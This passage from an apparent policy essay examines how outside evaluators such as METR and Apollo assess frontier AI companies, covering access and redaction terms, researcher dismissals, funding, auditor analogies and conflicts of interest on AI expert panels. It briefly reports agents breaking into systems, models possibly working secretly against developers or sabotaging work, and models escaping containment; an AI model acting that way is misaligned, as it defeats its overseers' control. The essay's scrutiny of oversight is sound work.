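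METR acknowledged this pressure in a footnote to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report on the Hugging Face attack. The investigators wrote that METR relies on good relationships with companies. They knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. Wanting future investigations to happen is a respectable motive, but it gave them a reason to be gentler than the evidence warranted.

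However, criticising a company does not always end an evaluator's access. In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were not detailed enough. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This is only one case, and Anthropic may have wanted the credibility that comes from giving access to a known critic.

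### What the agreements allow

Companies had shared confidential information with METR before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of unpublished information. METR says one of its employees spent three weeks in March attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents.

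The table compares four later arrangements. The sources for their terms are METR's Hugging Face report, CNA on the pilot, Reuters and Clubic on Anthropic, and the OpenAI and Apollo announcements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| | Hugging Face investigation (July–August) | Pilot at OpenAI (July–August) | METR at Anthropic (from October) | Four assessors at OpenAI (from November) |
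|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Three people for six days | Two people, over three weeks | Six people | Six from Apollo for four months, plus staff from METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, but not the main model involved | Internal code and documents, with an escort | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, depending on the assessor |
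| Interviews | Nine researchers | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo and Transluce can speak to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove anything non-public, and METR could state whether important material was missing | OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose this | Anthropic can remove only narrow categories, and METR can object publicly | OpenAI can remove confidential information, and Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |
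| Publication | Full report | Broad summary of a private 61-page report | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports |

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much an evaluation depends on what the company chooses to share. OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and used a broader search to supply almost 1,200 transcripts, many of them new. The investigators substantially revised their report as a result. Less experienced evaluators might not have noticed the gaps.

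METR and OpenAI also agreed on seven questions in advance. Six were similar to questions METR had already published, and OpenAI added the other. The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The report could therefore be entirely accurate without telling a legislator whether something similar was likely to happen again.

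The three investigators couldn't read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They left much of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and warned that these agents had made mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol was made by the company they were investigating and was one of the models involved in the incident. Nothing suggests that this biased the results, but a future investigation could check for bias by having another company's model read a sample of the transcripts.

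In the pilot, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they did not verify this.

Anthropic plans three levels of access. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is at this level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. At the second level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can dispute them in public. METR is at the third level, with similar publishing rights and access close to an employee's.

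A right of approval can make a favourable report almost worthless. In the earlier invented example, a clean result from an evaluator with full access lowered the chance of a dangerous flaw from 50% to about 38%, assuming the evaluator would publish either way. But a company could secretly hire three such evaluators, each with a 40% chance of finding a flaw, and publish only one clean report. If there is a flaw, at least one of the three will miss it about 94% of the time, so the company will nearly always have a clean report to publish. A reader who knew this should lower the estimate only to 48%. Naming evaluators in advance, as Anthropic did with SecureBio, makes it much harder to hide an unfavourable review, because people will notice if it never appears.

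OpenAI has given each of its four assessors a different job. Apollo is checking whether training gave OpenAI's models an incentive to work secretly against their developers, whether they do so in tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect it. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to, and has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to test the company's monitoring. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI runs on its models after their initial training. Goodfire will analyse models' internal calculations during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish what it learns.

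### Criticisms and replies

Critics complained first about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without "editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish. It confirmed that it wanted to approve reports by new evaluators.

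OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The evaluators in its summer pilot were not allowed to disclose this independently, but Apollo is under the November terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not because the conclusion is unfavourable.

Companies can make redactions more trustworthy by letting an evaluator compare the redacted and unredacted versions of a report. In early 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on whether its Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) then assessed the redactions against four criteria, which gave the public an outside opinion on redactions it couldn't check without seeing the missing passages.

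Other critics focused on how little OpenAI's assessors could see. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If someone outside the approved list contacts Apollo, it has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee who thinks the company is hiding something is unlikely to speak to it.

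OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz called the four assessors good choices and was glad the work was happening at all, but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

Mother Jones objected that OpenAI often approves both the members of the assessors' teams and the people they interview, and can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, trade secrets or technical difficulty. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI and the assessors published many of the terms themselves, so readers can judge those for themselves.

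Evaluators' right to say when a company withholds evidence is very important. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, and readers can draw their own conclusions, as they can from a missing test result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go further and count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do. This works less well when refusals are common, because readers can't tell which protect a trade secret and which hide a danger.

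Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance to show how much trust an audit deserves. In January 2026, the best existing practice reached only the first level. At the fourth, which is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. METR's access at Anthropic seems to go beyond what was usual in January, but METR still can't see everything.

Small teams are another concern. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He said they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents, whereas large banks have whole teams of rotating examiners. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called Anthropic's arrangement exactly the kind of oversight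 people had been asking for.

How much six people can find depends on how common the problem is. Suppose a company makes 1,000 safety decisions a year and the evaluators examine 100 of them at random. They have about an 88% chance of catching at least one bad decision if there were 20, but only a 10% chance if there was one. Six people could discover that a company is generally careless, but could easily miss the single mistake that leads to a disaster. Even these odds assume that the evaluators, not the company, choose the sample.

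The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that outside assessors should complement a company's own safety teams, which know its systems better. Its members would prefer not to hand control to outsiders, but they are right that the internal teams know more. An evaluator with six staff will do better by checking those teams' work than by trying to repeat it.

Some evaluators have other business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. They also called for broad access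 and protection from retaliation. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical for people to trust evaluators.

Goodfire raises a different problem, because a company could buy its evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But another offer could follow, and Goodfire's owners now know how much money they might make by staying on good terms with OpenAI. An evaluator could reduce this conflict of interest by promising not to sell itself to a company for several years after assessing it.

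### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

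Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said the dismissals showed everyone still at OpenAI that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

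OpenAI denied this. Its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They said the investigation had uncovered a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details because they generally keep employment matters private.

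Neither side has published enough evidence for an outsider to decide. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it cannot properly disclose, or may have used a confidentiality rule to remove people who were causing trouble. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee whose job is to explain a company's systems to outsiders can easily say more than a manager thinks they should.

In a letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and let its safety staff talk openly with outside researchers. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. In Goldman's terms, the statement has a ratio close to 1, so it is hardly evidence. OpenAI's actions provide more evidence. The three fired researchers had feared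 that it would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but in November it announced METR as one of its assessors. However, it also required Apollo to talk mainly to approved staff.

Whatever caused the dismissals, they give OpenAI's employees a reason to say less to evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. The letter included a request for written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would help even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because honest employees would know what they could say and OpenAI could show which rule someone had broken.

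### Who should pay evaluators

METR does not accept payment for assessing companies' risks, but it acknowledges that companies give it access to their models and tokens for using them. During the Hugging Face investigation, it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI in six days. That is about 3% of the $13.6 million it received in contributions in all of 2024. METR does not profit from the credits, but it could not easily afford to do such work without them.

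METR may soon be better able to cover its own costs. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, it announced in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months. Donations make an evaluator financially independent of its clients, but it still depends on its donors, some of whom may own shares in the companies it evaluates.

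Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. It said it does so because the work was urgent and there was no settled system for funding evaluators, and that the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the source of the money is only part of the problem. An evaluator may also fear losing business after an unfavourable report.

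Brundage and colleagues propose several rules to limit these pressures. An auditor's fee should not depend on the result. A lead auditor, unlike many of the company's own safety staff, should not directly own shares in the company under audit, and anyone else on the audit should disclose any shares they own directly. Auditors should wait before joining a company they have audited, and company staff should wait before becoming auditors. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent former employee could work on a narrow technical question under someone else's direction.

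Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid depending on one client for too much of their income. In other fields, the limit is typically 10% or 15% of annual fees. If all its clients paid the same, an evaluator would need at least ten to meet a 10% limit and seven to meet a 15% limit. Since only a few companies build frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that evaluators could find other customers.

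A limit on the share of revenue an evaluator can get from one company favours large firms, which are not necessarily more independent. Accenture's revenue is around $70 billion a year, so Anthropic's fees are a tiny fraction of it, but Accenture has a business partnership with Anthropic to protect. A small evaluator with one client would exceed the limit even if it had no other tie to the company.

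*Frontier AI Auditing* has many authors from organisations that would benefit if audits became common, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have a stake in recommending more audits. The paper's proposed limits on auditors are more convincing because they would restrict these same organisations.

### Lessons from auditors and bank examiners

The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 is the standard warning about auditors who depend on their clients. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. This was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a 10% limit on revenue from any one client would have had no effect. The pressure fell on the office and partners who handled Enron, because it was an enormous client for them. A limit for AI evaluators should therefore apply to the team as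 well as the organisation, and evaluators should be banned from selling other services to the companies they evaluate.

The best evidence for paying auditors differently comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). For a randomly chosen half of 473 factories, the environmental regulator assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

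The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund. Pollution is also easy to measure again, whereas two competent evaluators may disagree about whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate. Still, the same approach could work for the more factual parts of an evaluation. AI companies could pay a compulsory fee into a fund, and an independent body could use the fund to assign qualified evaluators to each company. Evaluators could then publish bad news without worrying that the company wouldn't hire them again.

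Anthropic prefers to compare embedded evaluators with bank examiners, whom regulators place inside large banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider. It admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike METR, examiners have a legal right of access that a bank can't refuse, and their agency can penalise a bank that ignores them. But METR can publish its conclusions, while bank examiners' findings are normally confidential. An evaluator without legal powers has more need of publicity, because the main way it can penalise a company is by embarrassing it.

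Legal powers have not always kept examiners independent. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. In 2009 he reported that its staff had deferred too much to the banks. One supervisor said he had seen "capture" set in within three weeks of starting the job.

In 2012 the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said her managers had pressed her to change her finding that the bank lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied firing her for that reason, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. Segarra had secretly recorded many hours of meetings, which let outsiders hear how cautiously some of her colleagues dealt with the bank, but the recordings can't establish why she was fired.

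A larger study suggests that money may not be the main reason examiners go easy on banks. In the United States, state and federal regulators take turns examining many banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how they rate the same bank. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found in 2014 that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. They linked the difference to state regulators' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, their resources. They found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking.

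These cases suggest that removing shares and fees will not be enough to keep embedded evaluators independent. Six people who spend months in Anthropic's offices may come to share their hosts' assumptions, as company employees do. Rotating them would reduce this risk, but each newcomer would need time to learn Anthropic's systems. The bank study suggests another remedy, which is to have a second organisation with different loyalties examine the same company and compare the results.

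### What the law requires

Most of these safeguards still depend on the companies' agreement. The White House Accord of September 2026 encourages AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but it is voluntary and doesn't specify how the evaluator should work.

California has started to regulate AI auditors. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets up a framework for "independent verification organisations" and another that creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CNBC. Fathom, the nonprofit that introduced the concept in 2025, wanted governments to license these organisations to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued that without government oversight, evaluators could depend on AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping" their work. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the California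 laws. An earlier California law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier AI developers to publish how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to hire any.

In July, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a bill in Congress that includes similar verification organisations. Fathom helped draft the bill, and OpenAI supports the part on verification organisations. A licence could set minimum standards for expertise and independence, but it would not guarantee access unless the law also required companies to open their records. It also would not stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator on the register.

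A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after American air crashes, and wanted the law to require it if companies refuse. The board can demand records and publishes its own conclusions, and it doesn't need an airline's permission to continue an investigation. Such a law would be most useful after serious incidents, when a company has the strongest reason to limit what outsiders see.

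## Choosing members for expert panels on AI

Evaluators study one company at a time, so governments also appoint panels of experts to weigh all the evidence about AI. Whoever appoints a panel has to decide how to handle experts with conflicts of interest. They can use any of four basic rules, or combine them.

| Rule | What happens to the panel's knowledge | What happens to its independence |
|---|---|---|
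| Exclude experts with conflicts | The panel loses whatever only they know | It improves, but only for the stakes that the rule lists |
| Admit them if they disclose | The panel keeps their knowledge | The stakes remain, and readers have to correct for them |
| Balance them against each other | The panel hears what each side knows | The stakes remain, and opposing biases may partly offset |
| Let them inform but not judge | The panel keeps what they are willing to share | People without conflicts decide, though the others may persuade them |

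Excluding experts with conflicts of interest does little harm when a panel can find good replacements, as the FDA perhaps could for its drug committees. In frontier AI, it would remove nearly everyone with private information. A ban on company employees would still admit a researcher whose nonprofit raises money by warning about AI.

Disclosure lets a panel keep experts with conflicts of interest, but readers may not know how much to discount their views. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Scientists on a public panel may behave better because they have reputations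 to protect, but the experiment suggests that disclosure is a weak safeguard on its own.

Balancing a panel gives it information from both sides, but opposing biases rarely cancel out completely. Someone also has to decide which side each expert is on, and experts appointed to represent a side may feel they have to defend it.

### The cancer agency's invited specialists

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, provides the best-known example of letting experts inform a decision without helping to make it. IARC convenes working groups of scientists to decide whether chemicals and other exposures can cause cancer. Before a meeting, each candidate declares their jobs, consulting work, research funding and other financial interests. According to one of its handbooks, IARC sends official invitations only after assessing these declarations,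 and it reviews them again when the meeting opens.

Someone with important knowledge and a conflict of interest can attend an IARC meeting as an "invited specialist". Invited specialists join the discussions, but they can't chair the meeting or a subgroup, write about the cancer data or take part in the evaluation. Observers, who may come from industry, have a smaller role. The chair can let them speak, usually after they have listened to a discussion, but under the IARC guidelines they should not try to influence the outcome.

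IARC also publishes significant conflicts of interest. Its *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018) lists the participants in a meeting about the agency's own rules and discloses that one of them, Daniele Wikoff, worked for a consulting firm that had done research for the American Beverage Association.

In comments on the same rules, the American Chemistry Council (ACC 2018), a trade association, objected to how IARC chose its working groups. It asked IARC to consider experts from all sectors, subject to strict rules on conflicts of interest, as other agencies do. The council had a clear stake, since its members make chemicals that IARC may classify as causes of cancer. Its concern that excluding industry scientists loses knowledge is reasonable, but these scientists can already contribute as invited specialists and mainly lack a say in the verdict.

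IARC's current rules guard against scientists promoting their own research, as well as against financial conflicts of interest. They require someone who did not work on a study to write or check the group's summary of it. AI panels could easily copy this rule.

The rest of IARC's system would be harder to copy, because IARC uses only publicly available information. Its invited specialists mostly help the group interpret studies that every member can read. An AI company's employee would often be describing unpublished tests, and the panel would have to take their word for the results. An AI panel would also need the data from those tests to have the same protection.

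### How three AI panels choose their members

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise research on AI risks without recommending policies | Report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects | Advise the regulators who enforce the EU's AI Act |
| Members | More than 30 writers, plus advisers | 40 | 60 |
| Who chooses them | The chair picks the writers, while governments and international bodies nominate an advisory panel | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints | The European Commission |
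| Ties to AI companies | No specific rule in the 2024 procedures | Allowed | No job or contract with an AI provider during the term |
| Public information on interests | Contributors' main affiliations | Short biographies | A declaration of interests from each member |
| Money and staff | The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, provide the secretariat | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund give money or other support, and UN bodies provide staff | The Commission pays expenses and some fees, and provides the secretariat |

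The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit. The procedures for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave him the final decision on its scope, writers and wording, so the report relied heavily on one person's judgment. Advisory panel members who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or appendix.

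The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives companies a role similar to that of IARC's invited specialists. It lists eighteen companies as reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It lists none of them as a writer's employer, and the writers decided which comments to accept.

The 2024 procedures call for transparency about contributors' interests, but a list of affiliations shows little about those interests. The 2026 list gives only Inria, a French public research institute, for Gaël Varoquaux, a senior adviser. He is one of the five researchers whose company ties were missing from the 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy. The list also doesn't mention shares, grants or past jobs.

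More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN panel, and three UN bodies reviewed the applications, according to Secretary-General António Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed 40 of the applicants for three years. Guterres had promised that they would be "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to a United Nations transcript.

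The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* do not fit that description. Joëlle Barral works for Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel for Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse for Microsoft and Silvio Savarese for Salesforce. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI. They serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for their employers, but their employers could still dismiss them. The EU's rule would exclude all five, an eighth of the panel.

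Some members also have ties to governments. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy for the Japanese government, which helps fund the panel. When the General Assembly made the appointments, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports.

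With 65 applicants for each place, the UN could probably have found enough qualified people outside the companies. Including company scientists may still be sensible, because they know things that outsiders do not. But readers would need to know more about these scientists' interests to judge what they say. In a June 2025 draft of the panel's terms, the United Nations (2025) encouraged candidates to disclose all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest, but the members page has no declarations.

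The EU took a stricter approach. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members, during their two-year term, from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Applicants use the form in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) to declare jobs, advisory roles and research funding over the previous five years, shareholdings above €10,000, and the interests of close family. A declared interest does not automatically disqualify a candidate. If the Commission finds a conflict, it can reject the candidate, or appoint them but exclude them from certain drafting, discussions or votes.

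Before the Commission appointed the panel, commentators disagreed about how strictly it should limit members' ties to industry. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that the Commission could not manage conflicts of interest, because AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics. It also warned that companies could get decisions overturned in court if the panel was not impartial. *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argued that many of the best experts have some tie to industry, and that this is acceptable if enough members have none and the group as a whole is impartial.

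The EU rule still allows several kinds of stake. It doesn't bar former employees, and the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, as a member. It also lists Charlotte Stix, who works for Apollo Research according to the Safety Report. Apollo now has an agreement to assess OpenAI's models, but the rule mentions only a member's own contracts, not an employer's. The Commission could still exclude her from work on OpenAI.

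Another member, Mantas Mazeika, works for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers (CAIS, 2026). His employer has a stake in whether people take those dangers seriously, even though it is not an AI provider. The form asks about nonprofits as well as companies, so readers can at least learn of such ties.

Members can also be close to the regulator. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces rules for general-purpose AI, made panel member Alessandro Abate its lead scientific adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. His dual role should help the panel give useful advice, but it could also be awkward for him to say that the AI Office has missed a danger.

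The three bodies also share people. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. At least ten of the EU panel's 60 members, including Bengio, helped to write, advised on or reviewed the 2026 Safety Report. If all three bodies reach the same conclusion, a legislator should not count it as three independent opinions.

### Criticism of the UN panel

The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned the panel's independence in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They complained that the panel had published no individual declarations of interest and had named its funders without disclosing how much each gave or on what conditions. They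 said this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel, and they did not doubt the members' integrity.

The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a committee reviews declarations in confidence. The UN panel on AI might also be checking its members' interests privately, but outsiders cannot tell.

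Their second complaint was about the role of governments. States appoint the panel's members, and its reports have to be ready for a diplomatic meeting whose date the panel does not control. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, and Tucker and colleagues could not tell whether governments would have similar power over the UN panel. Complete separation might not be ideal either. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need scientific advice that takes account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. A panel could let governments take part without hiding their influence by publishing their comments and its replies.

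Tucker and colleagues also asked why the report concentrated on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. When the report came out, Bengio, for example, said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). He may be right, and the panel may have had good reasons for its emphasis. A financial declaration would not answer their question, but an explanation of how the panel chose its topics and a record of where members disagreed would help. On disagreement, the report says only that "no member endorses every point".

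The critics disclose ties of their own. Virginia Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the publisher of their article, Tech Policy Press, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Neither tie gives them an obvious reason to attack the panel, and readers can check most of their complaints against the report.

The UN does not appear to have answered these criticisms directly. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest after *Byline Times* found close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. This supports the case for declarations of interest but does not answer the complaints about governments or evidence. Another critic, McNeil (2026), wrote in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But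 UN's Vision Entrenches It* that the panel still had to substantiate its claims to independence.

### Independent members, interested evidence

The third complaint from Tucker and colleagues would apply even if no member had a conflict of interest. The UN report warns that AI developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Yet its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, including test scores and estimates of how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete doubles. The report does not explain how it corrects for this.

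Evidence from AI developers deserves less weight than evidence from METR, which publishes the best-known estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete and depends on developers for access but not for fees. A panel could name who produced the evidence for each main finding, so that readers could tell the two apart.

The earlier model of bias and error shows why better rules on membership would not solve the problem. If 40 members with no stake all relied on the same company results, the invented figures used earlier for outsiders with shared ignorance would give an expected squared error of

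0.81 + (1.44 ÷ 40) = 0.846

About 96% of the total comes from the shared evidence, and adding 20 more members would reduce it only to 0.834. Independent members can notice and point out that a company's results look incomplete, but they cannot work out what the missing results were.

The EU panel has the same problem but more power to deal with it. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that in autumn 2026 the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. The companies had to say when their models had broken out of containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. The answers still come from the companies, but the AI Act allows the Commission to fine them for incorrect or misleading information, so lying is riskier than in a voluntary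 report.

Few panel members will see the confidential information their panel requests from companies. Under the European Commission regulation, the member leading a task can request this information if at least a third of the panel agrees. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it approves, only that member and the task's other contributors, normally three people altogether, can read the answer. A formal warning about a dangerous model needs a majority of the panel, at least 31 of its 60 members. Most voters would therefore have to trust the three who had seen the evidence, so conflicts of interest matter most when the Commission chooses those three.

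The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. They would still need access to the company's model, but they could run their own tests instead of relying on the company's results.
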